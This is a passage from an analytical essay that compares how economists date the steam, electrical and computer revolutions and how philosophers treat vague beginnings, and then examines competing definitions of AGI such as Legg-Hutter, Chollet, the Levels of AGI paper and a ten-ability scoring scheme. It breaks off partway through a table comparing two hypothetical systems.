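No statistician in 1800 could have detected steam's contribution of one-hundredth of a percentage point. Water wheels still supplied more than three times as much power as steam engines, and steam did not match them until 1830. Watt's engine ran at low pressure and burned about two and a half times as much coal for the same work as the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century. In a Lancashire textile mill, a horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and £8 by 1870. When steam's contribution peaked, about two-thirds of it came from railways,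 an industry that did not exist when Watt took out his patent.

These estimates leave out any productivity gains that steam brought elsewhere, for example by letting factories cluster in large towns. Crafts thinks such gains were negligible before 1850 and perhaps considerable afterwards, so including them would make steam's effect look even later. The length of the delay depends more on the chosen starting point. Crafts puts it at about eighty years from Watt's engine, but it would be nearly 140 if counted from 1712, when Thomas Newcomen had a steam engine pumping water out of a mine.

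### Electric motors, and the factories that had to be rebuilt for them

People recognised electricity much sooner. By 1900, when the Paris exposition had a Palace of Electricity, the public could see that something new had arrived, but most factories and homes did not yet use electricity. The economist Paul David made this point in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electrical generator). Pethokoukis (2023) quotes its main figures in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. At the turn of the century, some twenty years after Thomas Edison's light bulb, 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery.

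*Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that electric motors supplied less than 0.5% of factory power at the end of the 1880s, roughly 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) estimates the share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Productivity growth rose during the later part of this climb. For about thirty years, output in American manufacturing had grown less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it. Between 1919 and 1929 the gap was more than 5% a year, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries.

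The delay had a lot to do with factory buildings. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran down from the shafts to the machines. The first factories to electrify mostly kept this arrangement but replaced the engine with a few large motors, each turning a section of shaft that drove a group of machines. This "group drive" saved some energy but left the work much as it was.

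The larger gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Machines no longer had to stand in line under a shaft, so engineers could arrange them in the order materials passed through the plant. Walls no longer had to hold up heavy shafting, so factories could be lighter and have a single storey. A manager could also stop one department for repairs or changes without stopping the rest. But this required a new factory, and it made no sense to tear down an old one that still worked. Electricity from the regional power companies became much cheaper only after about 1914. Architects and engineers also had to work out the details industry by industry.

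David's account of why electricity did little for productivity before 1914 is persuasive, but his explanation of the surge in the 1920s is less secure. He and Wright acknowledge that the technology was only half of the explanation. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, which had brought in more than a million people a year, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. This gave employers a strong reason to get more out of each worker, whatever powered the machines. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared the use of electricity in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found no general boost to productivity as it spread. If they are right, an observer waiting for a productivity surge to confirm the electrical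 age might never have seen one in some countries where factories electrified.

The wait would have been long in any case. David showed algebraically that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after it is more than halfway through its spread. The evidence is therefore clearest after most adopters have already decided to use the technology.

### Computers and the missing productivity

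David had in mind a newer puzzle, which the economist Robert Solow described in the New York Times Book Review in July 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American productivity growth had slumped in the early 1970s, just as computers were becoming cheap. According to David, output per hour grew by only 0.83% a year between 1988 and 1996, even more slowly than in the previous sixteen years.

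Growth in output per hour then recovered, from 1.54% a year in 1991 to 1995 to 2.43% in 1996 to 2001, according to calculations by the Federal Reserve economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel that Crafts reproduces. The part due to computers, software and telecommunications equipment rose from 0.87 to 1.79 percentage points, enough to account for the whole improvement.

By the same calculations, computers were already adding more to productivity growth in the 1980s, when Solow made his remark, than steam ever had in Britain. From 1974 to 1990, these technologies contributed 0.68 percentage points a year, half of all the growth in output per hour, while steam never contributed more than 0.38. Some of the difference arises because American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, but removing that adjustment would lower the computer figure by less than 0.2 points.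 The contribution was hard to see because productivity growth from other sources was so slow. Crafts suggests that the true paradox may be that people had expected so much.

But nobody had these results in 1987, and economists were slow to accept the recovery when it came. In January 2000, about four years into the rise, David reported that even the optimists mostly wanted to wait and see, because a few good years could be a passing boom.

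Steam took 80 years to produce a clear acceleration by Crafts's estimate, and electricity took about 40 by David's. The computer took about 25, counting from Intel's first microprocessor in 1971. These figures are weak evidence that the next delay will be shorter still, because there are only three cases and their starting points are debatable. If the computer age started with the first commercial mainframes of the early 1950s, its delay was about 45 years, slightly longer than electricity's.

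### Why measured productivity can fall first

Part of the delay may come from the way statisticians measure productivity. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) observe in *The Productivity J-Curve* that before a general-purpose technology pays off, companies have to invest a great deal in redesigning processes, retraining staff and developing new products. Most of this spending produces nothing that accountants can record on a balance sheet.

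A hypothetical firm of 100 people makes 100 units of goods a year. It adopts new software, and for one year 10 of the staff stop making goods and reorganise the work around it. The next year they return to their old jobs, and the better process lets the firm make 102 units.

| | Before | Reorganising | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Goods that statisticians count | 100 | 90 | 102 |
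| New process, which they don't count | 0 | worth 10 | 0 |
| Measured output per worker | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.02 |

In the middle year the firm makes 90 units of goods and gives up another 10 to develop a new way of working. Statisticians count the wages of all 100 people as inputs but leave the new process out of the output, so productivity seems to fall by 10%. The next year it seems to rise by 13%. That is also misleading, because the extra two units are the return on the process the firm developed earlier, which statisticians who don't know about it will mistake for higher productivity. If they counted the process as an output when it was created and as an input when it was used, they would find that this imaginary firm's productivity never changed. On a chart, the measured line dips and then rises above its starting level, roughly like a J.

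For a whole economy, the error is roughly:

measured growth − true growth ≈ (c × growth of hidden capital) − (v × growth of hidden investment)

Here c is the share of income that the hidden assets earn, and v is hidden investment as a share of output. Early on, firms increase hidden investment quickly but have accumulated few hidden assets, so the second term is larger and measured productivity grows more slowly than true productivity. Later, hidden investment levels off while the assets keep accumulating, so the first term is larger and measured productivity grows faster than true productivity.

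Brynjolfsson and his co-authors applied the model to research spending, software and computer hardware in the United States. They estimated that the level of total factor productivity was 11.3% higher than the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017. They found that the effects for AI were still small in 2018 but growing. The size of these corrections is uncertain because they inferred the value of the hidden assets partly from share prices, and investors can be too optimistic.

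The model is also of limited help with dating. If the reorganisation in the example had been a waste of time and the firm had gone back to making 100 units, the middle year would have looked exactly the same. We should therefore expect weak productivity both early in a technological revolution and when companies invest heavily in something that doesn't work. David also warned that firms in such a transition may spend heavily on blind alleys. The J-curve explains how a technology can be important even though productivity hasn't risen, but it isn't evidence that productivity will rise.

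### Starting the clock at 1%

If the effects come so late, one alternative is to date a revolution by use, with a low threshold. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, start an era when a technology reaches 1% diffusion in the median sector. For electricity, they used the share of power that came from electric motors in 15 branches of American manufacturing. They drew a straight line between figures for about 1890 and 1900, and estimated that the median branch passed 1% in 1894. For information technology, they used the share of computer equipment and software in the capital stock of 62 sectors across the economy, and got 1971.

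The rule prevents people from choosing a start date to suit a favourite invention. Without it, they could date the electricity era from Edison's bulb in 1879 or his New York power station in 1882, and the computing era from 1952, when a mainframe was used to predict the result of the presidential election. Using the median also prevents one early-adopting industry from determining the start date. By 1975 the leading sectors had IT shares above 5%, while some others hardly adopted IT until after 1985.

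Using a threshold still requires choosing a percentage. Jovanovic and Rousseau put "right" in quotation marks when they discuss whether 1% is the right percentage, and they use 1% mainly to apply the same standard to both technologies. A threshold of half of all factory power would date the start of the electrical era to around 1919, a quarter of a century later than the 1% threshold does. Even the 1% standard is only loosely the same for both technologies, because one percentage is a share of manufacturing horsepower and the other is a share of capital across the whole economy.

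Someone could almost have applied the rule to electricity at the time. Anyone with the census returns of 1890 and 1900 could have done the calculation within a few years of the second census, but they would have needed to know that electric motors were what to count. Internal-combustion engines were also gaining a share of American factory power, and that share later levelled off. At 1%, it would have been hard to tell which of the two would take over.

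Nobody in 1971 had the figures needed to date the start of the computing revolution to that year, because American statisticians did not treat business software as investment until 1999. Jovanovic and Rousseau also valued all equipment at 1996 prices, so their date depends on how fast computers improved over the 25 years after 1971. Computing power was so much cheaper by 1996 that a 1971 computer counts for very little at those prices. At 1971 prices, computers' share would have been larger, and the median sector would probably have passed 1% earlier.

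### Starting it with a founding event

Carlota Perez, who studies the history of technology and finance, picks an event instead. Perez (2009), in *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms*, lists five technological revolutions, each of which began with what she calls a "big bang":

| Revolution | Founding event | Year |
|---|---|---|
| The Industrial Revolution | Richard Arkwright's cotton mill opens at Cromford | 1771 |
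| Steam and railways | Trial of the *Rocket* locomotive for the Liverpool to Manchester line | 1829 |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | Andrew Carnegie's steel plant opens in Pittsburgh | 1875 |
| Oil, the car and mass production | The first Model T leaves Ford's plant in Detroit | 1908 |
| Information and telecommunications | Intel announces its microprocessor | 1971 |

Perez's dates differ from the ones above because she dates clusters of technologies, not single ones. In her scheme, Watt's engine does not start a revolution, steam begins sixty years after his patent, and electricity shares a founding event with steel. To count as a revolution, a cluster must have technologies and markets that depend on one another, and it must be able to transform the rest of the economy. She thinks it is mainly the second condition that justifies the word "revolution".

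It is also the condition that nobody can check at the time. Some of Perez's events were public sensations, such as the *Rocket*, which thousands of people turned out to watch, but the microprocessor was not. According to David, it came out of an attempt to make a more flexible calculator, and even that use proved uneconomic because specialised chips were cheaper. Perez opened her 2002 book by calling the launch "a small event", in a passage reproduced by the blog post *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2005). A reader of the trade press in November 1971 could have known all about the new chip without knowing that it was a big bang.

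Both rules give 1971 for computing, but their agreement falls short of confirmation because Jovanovic and Rousseau also had the microprocessor in mind, and present the 1% rule as another way of reaching dates they had already associated with particular events. There is no outside standard to check the rules against. Perez and Murray Leach (2022), in *Technological Revolutions*, compared the schemes of economists, historians, Marxists and management writers, and concluded that they can't be judged correct or incorrect, because each is a theory built to answer its own question.

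Perez has since applied her rule to AI while events were still unfolding. When Wladawsky-Berger (2024) asked her whether AI could be the start of a sixth revolution, she said no, describing it as a continuation of the information revolution that began with the microprocessor and was still far from complete after forty years. On this view, it is a mistake to look for the start of an AI era, much as it would be to look for the start of an electric-motor era within her age of steel. A critic could reply that she counted railways as a new revolution even though the engine they ran on was already decades old in 1829.

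## Why does a gradual change have no agreed first moment?

Even a complete historical record would not settle when the Industrial Revolution began, partly because words like "industrial" have no exact boundary. "General intelligence" has the same problem, and philosophers have argued about such words since the fourth century BC.

### A row of slightly better models

One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. So two grains don't make a heap, nor do three, and eventually we reach the absurd conclusion that a million don't either. This is the sorites paradox, from *soros*, the Greek for "heap". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), philosophers usually credit it to Eubulides of the Megarian school.

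We can build the same argument from a row of 1,001 AI models, all tested on the same 1,000 tasks, which cover everything an able adult can do. Model 0 fails every task, model 1 can do one, model 2 can do two, and so on up to model 1,000, which can do them all.

- Model 0 is not AGI.
- If model 0 is not AGI, then model 1 is not AGI.
- If model 1 is not AGI, then model 2 is not AGI.
- And so on, up to model 1,000, which is therefore not AGI.

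The argument also works in reverse. If model 1,000 is AGI, and losing one task never stops a model from being AGI, then model 0 is AGI even though it can do nothing. To stop the argument in either direction, someone has to insist that one extra task separates an ordinary program from AGI, for example between models 731 and 732.

The paradox arises only when each item in a series differs slightly from the next, and AI releases differ by more than that. If one release had jumped from a system that nobody would call AGI to one that everybody would, people could agree on the date even though the word is vague. The first nuclear explosion has an agreed date, 16 July 1945, because nothing before it came close. AI models have improved in many smaller steps. Laboratories also save intermediate copies of a model during training, and the steps between those copies are smaller than the steps between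 releases.

### A hidden date, a range of dates or a matter of degree

Some philosophers, called epistemicists, think a sharp line exists but nobody can find it. On their view, one model in the row is the first AGI. The epistemicist Timothy Williamson holds that the way people use a word fixes its boundary, but in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. Close to the line, a model that is AGI is almost identical to one that isn't, so anyone who correctly calls it AGI is only lucky. If this is right, AGI began or will begin on an exact day, which may already have passed without anyone being able to know. The line could also move if people started using the word differently.

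Epistemicism keeps ordinary logic intact, since every statement remains either true or false. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we couldn't recognise the correct rule linking a word's use to its boundaries even if we found it, because we would already need to know the boundaries to check it. The view is especially hard to accept for AGI. The term is about thirty years old and people openly disagree about how to use it, so it is difficult to see how their usage could single out model 732.

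Supervaluationists think that our use of a word leaves its boundary partly undecided, and that there are many acceptable ways to make it exact. A statement is true if it holds on all of them, false if it holds on none, and otherwise neither true nor false. "One of these models is the first AGI" is then true, because wherever we acceptably draw the line, some model is the first to cross it. But no particular model is the first on every acceptable line, so it is not true of any particular model that it is the first AGI. Critics find this odd, since we normally expect that if it is true that some model came first, it is true of a particular one.

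This approach works quite well for the Industrial Revolution. Suppose each acceptable criterion *c* gives a starting date *d(c)*. Then the statement "it had begun by year *t*" is:

- true if *t* is no earlier than the latest *d(c)*
- false if *t* is before the earliest *d(c)*
- neither true nor false in between, which is the grey zone

The earliest of the ten dates for the Industrial Revolution in the earlier table is 1270. Supervaluationists accept only criteria that get the clear cases right, and England in 1300 clearly had no industrial revolution, so they must reject 1270. The other nine dates range from the 1540s, based on the switch to coal, to 1822.

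| Statement | Criteria on which it holds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It had begun by 1300 | 0 of 9 | False |
| It had begun by 1700 | 4 of 9 | Neither |
| It had begun by 1850 | 9 of 9 | True |

Some statements about the grey zone are still true. "If it had begun by 1700, it had begun by 1750" is true on every criterion, even though "it had begun by 1700" is neither true nor false.

The decision to exclude 1270 is the weak point. Someone who regards coal as a cause of the revolution rather than its first stage could also exclude the 1540s, which would shrink the grey zone. The edges of the grey zone are therefore vague too, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. This is a practical problem for AGI, because people can reach either answer on whether it has begun by dismissing inconvenient criteria as unreasonable.

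Degree theorists let truth vary between 0 and 1. "Model 0 is not AGI" is completely true, and the same statement becomes 0.001 less true with each later model, until it is completely false of model 1,000. In a standard version, each "if" step in the argument is then 0.999 true. Nobody objects to any single step, but the small losses of truth add up over a thousand steps to a false conclusion. On this view, AGI arrives by degrees and has no first day, so anyone who wants a date has to choose how true "this model is AGI" must be for the model to count.

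The numbers are hard to justify. Model 732 is 0.732 of the way to AGI only if every task matters equally. Similarly, calling "the Industrial Revolution had begun by 1700" four-ninths true gives every historian's criterion equal weight, and the figure would change if somebody proposed a tenth criterion.

Degrees of truth are also easy to confuse with probabilities. A person who thinks there is a 60% chance that AGI has arrived may be unsure what the models can do, and should change the figure after seeing more tests. But someone could know everything about the models and still think the claim is 60% true, in which case more tests would give them no reason to change the figure.

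### Three reasons a beginning can be unclear

Philosophers devised these theories mainly for words like "bald" and "tall", where the only question is where to draw the line on a single scale. The row of 1,001 models is that kind of case. But the criteria for the Industrial Revolution measure several things, including coal, jobs, wages and output, and a date can be unclear for reasons unrelated to vagueness.

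One reason a gradual change may have no agreed first moment is that it can involve several scales that don't move together. In England a child becomes criminally responsible at 10, can drive a car at 17 and can vote at 18. Each of these dates is exact to the day, but there is still no single answer to when the child became an adult. Similarly, if one AI model is very good at mathematics but very bad at errands, and another is fairly good at both, there may be no fact about which is closer to AGI. We then can't put the models in order, which the sorites argument requires. The Encyclopedia gives the example of two reddish patches that differ in hue and brightness, where neither may be redder than the other.

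People can also disagree about which scale matters. Suppose one parent thinks their daughter becomes an adult when she gains the right to vote, and the other thinks she becomes one when she earns a living. They may agree about every date in her life and still each think the other has misunderstood what it means to be an adult.

These problems need different remedies. If one scale is vague, people can agree on a cut-off and lose little, as economists did when they dated the electrical era from 1% adoption. If several scales diverge, giving several dates is more honest. Neither remedy will satisfy people who disagree about which scale matters, because at least one side will think the cut-off or the list measures the wrong thing. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) makes a related point about developers who try to treat the indeterminacy in a system's specification as technical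 uncertainty. More data can reduce uncertainty but can't settle what a word should mean.

### Why people don't simply agree to differ

If two people mean different things by "AGI", they could use two words and stop arguing. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, tried to explain why people often refuse to do this. Examining the paint can settle whether a picture is painted in oils, because people normally agree on what "painted in oils" means, but it can't settle whether the picture is a work of art. Gallie thought that disputes over concepts such as art and democracy are endless but still reasonable, because each side has respectable arguments.

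Gallie imagined a championship in a game like skittles. Each team has its own style of bowling, which might rely on speed, direction or spin. There are no points or judges, and the season never ends. The champions are whichever team plays best, and each team's supporters sincerely believe that theirs does. One team may have the largest and loudest following at a given time, but the other teams' supporters don't take this as proof that it plays best.

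He listed five conditions for a concept of this kind:

1. It credits someone or something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders.
4. What counts as achieving it can change with circumstances, in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others use the word differently, and defends its own use against theirs.

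Gallie considered the objection that the supporters might simply be confused, with one team playing a game of fast bowling and another a game of straight bowling. He answered that the teams are competing at the same game if they all learned it by imitating the same model, such as a famous earlier team, and came to value different features of its play. *When I say … essentially contested concept* (Bowker, 2026) gives an example from medicine, where doctors disagree about whether professionalism is more about autonomy or accountability, and both camps claim the physician William Osler as their ancestor.

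Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that AGI partly fits Gallie's account. People treat general intelligence as an achievement, it has many parts, new systems change what people expect of it, and the rival camps know that they disagree. Some prominent definitions are based on a system's performance and breadth, others on how its mental abilities compare with those of a well-educated adult, and others on how efficiently it learns. In Aguilera Briones's view, these are "three quantities" rather than three estimates of one, so more evidence about what AI can do will not settle the dispute by itself. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) likewise traces the lack of an agreed definition to conflicting values.

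Aguilera Briones leaves open whether the camps share a model in Gallie's sense. The human mind is the obvious candidate, since most definitions compare machines with people. It fits fairly well for the camps that care about learning or breadth of ability, but less well if AGI means a machine that can replace most paid workers, because a machine can replace a worker by being cheaper, even if it doesn't think much like a person. That part of the dispute may be simple confusion.

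We could test this if everyone stopped using the word and spoke only of "worker-replacing AI" and "fast-learning AI". If the argument stopped, it was about a label. Gallie's account would fit if people kept arguing about which of the two deserved to be called general intelligence. Some of the argument would probably continue, because the label brings prestige and investment.

Evidence alone won't settle the dispute over systems in the grey zone. But a system could become so capable that it met every serious definition, and then nobody would have much reason to deny that AGI existed. People would still disagree about when it began, as they do about the Industrial Revolution.

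### AGI relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, claims that a statement like "AGI arrived in 2026" isn't false but undefined. In place of "A is AGI", Majumdar writes:

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

T is a set of tasks, and μ is a distribution that gives each task a weight, such as how often it comes up. Π measures performance and B is the budget of time, computing power and other resources. Majumdar then lists nine conditions that a system must meet. The simplest is breadth, which says that for a task drawn at random according to μ:

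P(performance ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here θ is the pass mark and δ is the share of failures allowed. Suppose δ is 5%, and a system passes 97% of the tasks in an office but only 60% of the things an eight-year-old does in a day. It has the required breadth if the weights reflect office work, but not if they reflect a child's day. Majumdar is right that somebody has to choose the weights.

Averaging over every possible task doesn't avoid the choice. Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that covers a huge range of environments and gives more weight to simpler ones. But how simple an environment is depends on the idealised computer used to describe it. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) reports that the right choice of computer can make any program rank as optimal.

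Majumdar's stronger claims are less convincing. To prove that AGI status depends on the distribution of tasks, the paper compares a world containing only a task that a system does well with a world containing only a task that it does badly. Nobody would test general intelligence with a single task. The proof shows that extreme distributions can give different results, but not that sensible ones do.

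The paper also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can cost a system its AGI status, but its proof requires a change larger than δ, the failure rate the definition tolerates. More generally, if a system currently fails a share *f* of tasks, the mix has to shift by more than δ − *f* before the system loses the required breadth. If the definition allows a 5% failure rate and the system fails 1% of tasks, more than 4% of the total weight has to move to tasks the system fails. Only a system that barely qualifies is at risk from a tiny change. A later theorem about robustness contains a similar mistake, because it treats any nonzero chance of failure as too much, though the condition allows some.

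Another argument uses Rice's theorem, a result about the limits of computation, to show that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it is AGI. The theorem also rules out such a procedure for deciding whether a program plays legal chess, but people still test chess programs without much trouble.

Majumdar concludes that predictions of when AGI will arrive are "category errors", but it would be fairer to call many of them incomplete. "The first day of the year warm enough for swimming" depends on the swimmer, but it has a date once we know who is swimming. We may not even have to specify a single distribution of tasks, because a supervaluationist can call a system AGI if it passes on every distribution that a reasonable person would choose. Majumdar leaves room for this by allowing claims about a restricted set of distributions, although people would then have to agree on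 which ones are reasonable.

### Beginnings that only hindsight can identify

In May 1618, Protestant nobles in Prague threw two of the emperor's governors and a secretary out of a castle window. Historians usually treat this as the start of the Thirty Years War. A witness might have said a war was beginning, but nobody could have known it was the Thirty Years War, because that description depends on the war ending in 1648.

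The American philosopher Arthur Danto called statements of this kind narrative sentences. *Knowledge and Narrative* (van den Akker, 2025) explains that they refer to at least two events at different times but describe only the earlier one. Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens at the moment it happens, even in other people's minds. The chronicler's complete record of 1618 would not contain the sentence "The Thirty Years War began today". *Danto's Dialectic* reads this as a defence of historians, because hindsight, which sceptics regard as a barrier to knowing the past, makes such knowledge possible.

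Whether "AGI began in 2026" is a narrative sentence depends on what the speaker means by it:

| Meaning | When the Ideal Chronicler could know it | Narrative sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| A 2026 system was the first to reach a stated level of ability | As soon as it reached that level | No |
| In 2026, AI first did most paid work | As soon as it did so | No |
| In 2026, a period comparable to the Industrial Revolution began | Only after much of that period had happened | Yes |

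The first two meanings resemble "a war is beginning". The word "first" refers only to earlier systems, so nothing that happens after 2026 can change the answer. Ordinary people might have to wait years for tests or employment figures, but the chronicler would not, because that delay comes from gathering evidence.

The third meaning is different because whether it applies depends on future events. If AI progress stalled in 2027 and companies gave up on the technology, 2026 would not have been the start of such a period, however impressive its models were.

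Danto thought this feature set history apart from science, but *What did Danto show?* argues that science shares it. When a group of animals splits off from the rest of its species, even a biologist with perfect information at the time can't tell whether a new species is beginning, because that depends on what happens over many generations.

Waiting helps, since by 1648 people knew how long the war had lasted. But after two centuries of waiting, "industrial" is still vague and people still haven't settled which scale matters.

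*What did Danto show?* also gives another reason people can miss the importance of what is in front of them: they lack the right concept. In 1831 Charles Darwin spent hours examining the rocks of a Welsh valley without noticing the signs that glaciers had carved it, which he recognised only years later. Later historians may likewise date the present change by a concept that nobody has thought of yet, instead of by AGI. Research can supply a missing concept at the time, though not knowledge of events that haven't happened.

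## What do the competing definitions of AGI require?

The choice of definition matters because AI has progressed unevenly. AI systems exceed experts at some tasks and fail at others that most people find easy, so a system may meet one definition of AGI years before it meets another. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, points out that AI once looked as if it might improve at nearly everything at once, as a child does. A system would then have met all the popular definitions at about the same time.

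Anyone defining AGI must choose which tasks count, which people the machine must match and how reliably, and whether ability is enough or the machine must be in use. The choice often depends on a single word. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, quoted by Todd in *Do we already have AGI?*, asks for "nearly all of the cognitive things that humans do", while Hassabis's researchers ask only for "most". A system that could do everything except remember yesterday's conversation would fail Hassabis's definition but could meet his researchers' definition.

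### A score over every environment

The most abstract definition leaves people out. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in the work quoted by jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, described intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned this into a formula, which looks like this if *e* stands for an environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(e)) × V(π, e), summed over every e in E

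- π (pi) is the agent, which could be a program or a person.
- *e* is one environment, meaning anything that the agent can act in and that gives it observations and rewards, such as a board game or a stock market.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate.
- V(π, e) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(e) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Simple environments have short programs.
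- 2^(−K(e)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- Σ means adding up the results, and Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's intelligence.

An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about 1/1,000,000. If an agent's expected reward is 0.9 in the first and 0.5 in the second, the first adds about 1,800 times as much to its score.

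The formula can't date the arrival of AGI because it provides a scale without a threshold. Nobody knows the human score, which would be the natural threshold. No procedure can compute K for every environment, and the weights also depend on the idealised computer that runs the programs. Legg later turned to comparisons with people. According to jasmi.news, he said in 2023 that humans are the most natural "reference machine" for judging a task's complexity.

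François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, objects to measuring performance at all. He argues that developers can buy skill at almost anything with enough training data, so skill alone tells us little about intelligence. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, taking account of what it knew beforehand, how much practice it had, and how different the new tasks were from the old. His full formula is long, but its core is roughly a ratio:

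intelligence ≈ (skill reached × novelty of the tasks) ÷ (prior knowledge + practice)

Chollet judges intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. If two programs start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new card game, one after 20 hands and the other after two million, he would call the first far more intelligent. Testing only how well they play would miss this difference. His benchmarks therefore use strange visual puzzles, designed to be easy for people and hard for computers, which a system can't solve by recalling its training.

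This definition explains why someone can be unimpressed by a machine that outperforms lawyers at law. But it has no natural passing score either, unless we again base one on human performance. The ratio also leaves out the cost of computing, so a system can need very little practice and still be too expensive to use. Chollet told Science News (*As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*) that OpenAI's o3 model cost about $30 per ARC-AGI task in an efficient mode and could cost about $3,000 in a less efficient one.

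### Levels measured against skilled adults

Legg also co-wrote *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), the best-known attempt to grade AI against people. The paper reviews nine earlier definitions and draws principles from them. Under these principles, AGI should depend on what a system can do, not how it does it, so consciousness and brain-like processing are irrelevant. Physical tasks are optional, but a system must have metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Tests should use tasks that people value, and a system can qualify by demonstrating its abilities, even if no one deploys it.

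They then graded systems by performance, separately for narrow and general ones:

| Level | Performance | A narrow system at this level | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | – | Calculator software | Online services that pass the work to people |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
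| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

Morris and colleagues renamed the fourth level "Exceptional" in 2025. They consider level 2, "Competent AGI", the closest match to what most people had meant by AGI.

From level 2 upwards, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, which makes the test much harder. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 adults speak Portuguese, and a system translates from Portuguese better than 40 of them. It also beats the 900 who don't speak the language, so it is at the 94th percentile of all adults but only the 40th percentile of Portuguese speakers, which is too low to qualify as Competent. Todd prefers the comparison with skilled adults because employers don't hire at random.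 That is a good reason if we care about jobs, but less so if we want to know whether a machine has the general abilities of an ordinary person, since most ordinary people can't translate Portuguese.

A system's level is the minimum it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were already Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they classed the models as "Emerging AGI". Todd reports that the 2025 update placed no system higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which uses "AGI" for the Competent level, likewise describes current models as superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough". If so, the first AGI under this definition will be far better than people at many tasks by the time it catches up on the rest.

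Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks a system must pass or what share of them. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people aren't good at everything either. They write that testers can show a system isn't AGI at a given level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. But they would also credit a system with a level if it passed the majority of a broad benchmark. These two rules conflict for a system that handles 95% of the tasks but fails at some that any adult can do.

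The two columns for "narrow" and "general" are also rather crude, since the scheme treats generality as a matter of degree. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) instead proposes graded levels of generality, one of which requires success across the majority of human cognitive domains. Such levels would at least make clear which systems are close to counting as general, though someone would still have to decide how to count domains.

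Grading a system's ability instead of its use causes fewer problems, but the two can be hard to separate. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it drew better than most people, despite getting the number of fingers wrong. They thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most users didn't know how to write prompts that would get its best results.

### Ten abilities and one number

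Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to supply the missing list of tasks from psychology. They count a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which abilities tend to go together in more than a century of mental tests. It covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10%, and a system is AGI when it scores 100%.

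| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Saying what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Finding typos | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solving a geometry problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip around fixed flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Reversing a list of numbers | 2% | 4% |
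| Long-term memory storage | Recalling an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Answering without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Spotting what is missing from a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reacting quickly to a colour | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5's total of 57% depends on how its ten scores are combined, so it does not necessarily mean that GPT-5 was a bit more than halfway to AGI. Combining the scores differently can also change whether a system qualifies as AGI.

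Imagine that a successor to GPT-5 gets full marks for everything except long-term memory storage, where it still scores zero. Call it system A. System B gets 8 out of 10 for every ability. We could set the pass mark at an average of 80%, or require at least 7 out of 10 on every ability:

| | Average | Lowest score | Average of 80% or more | At least 7 on every ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
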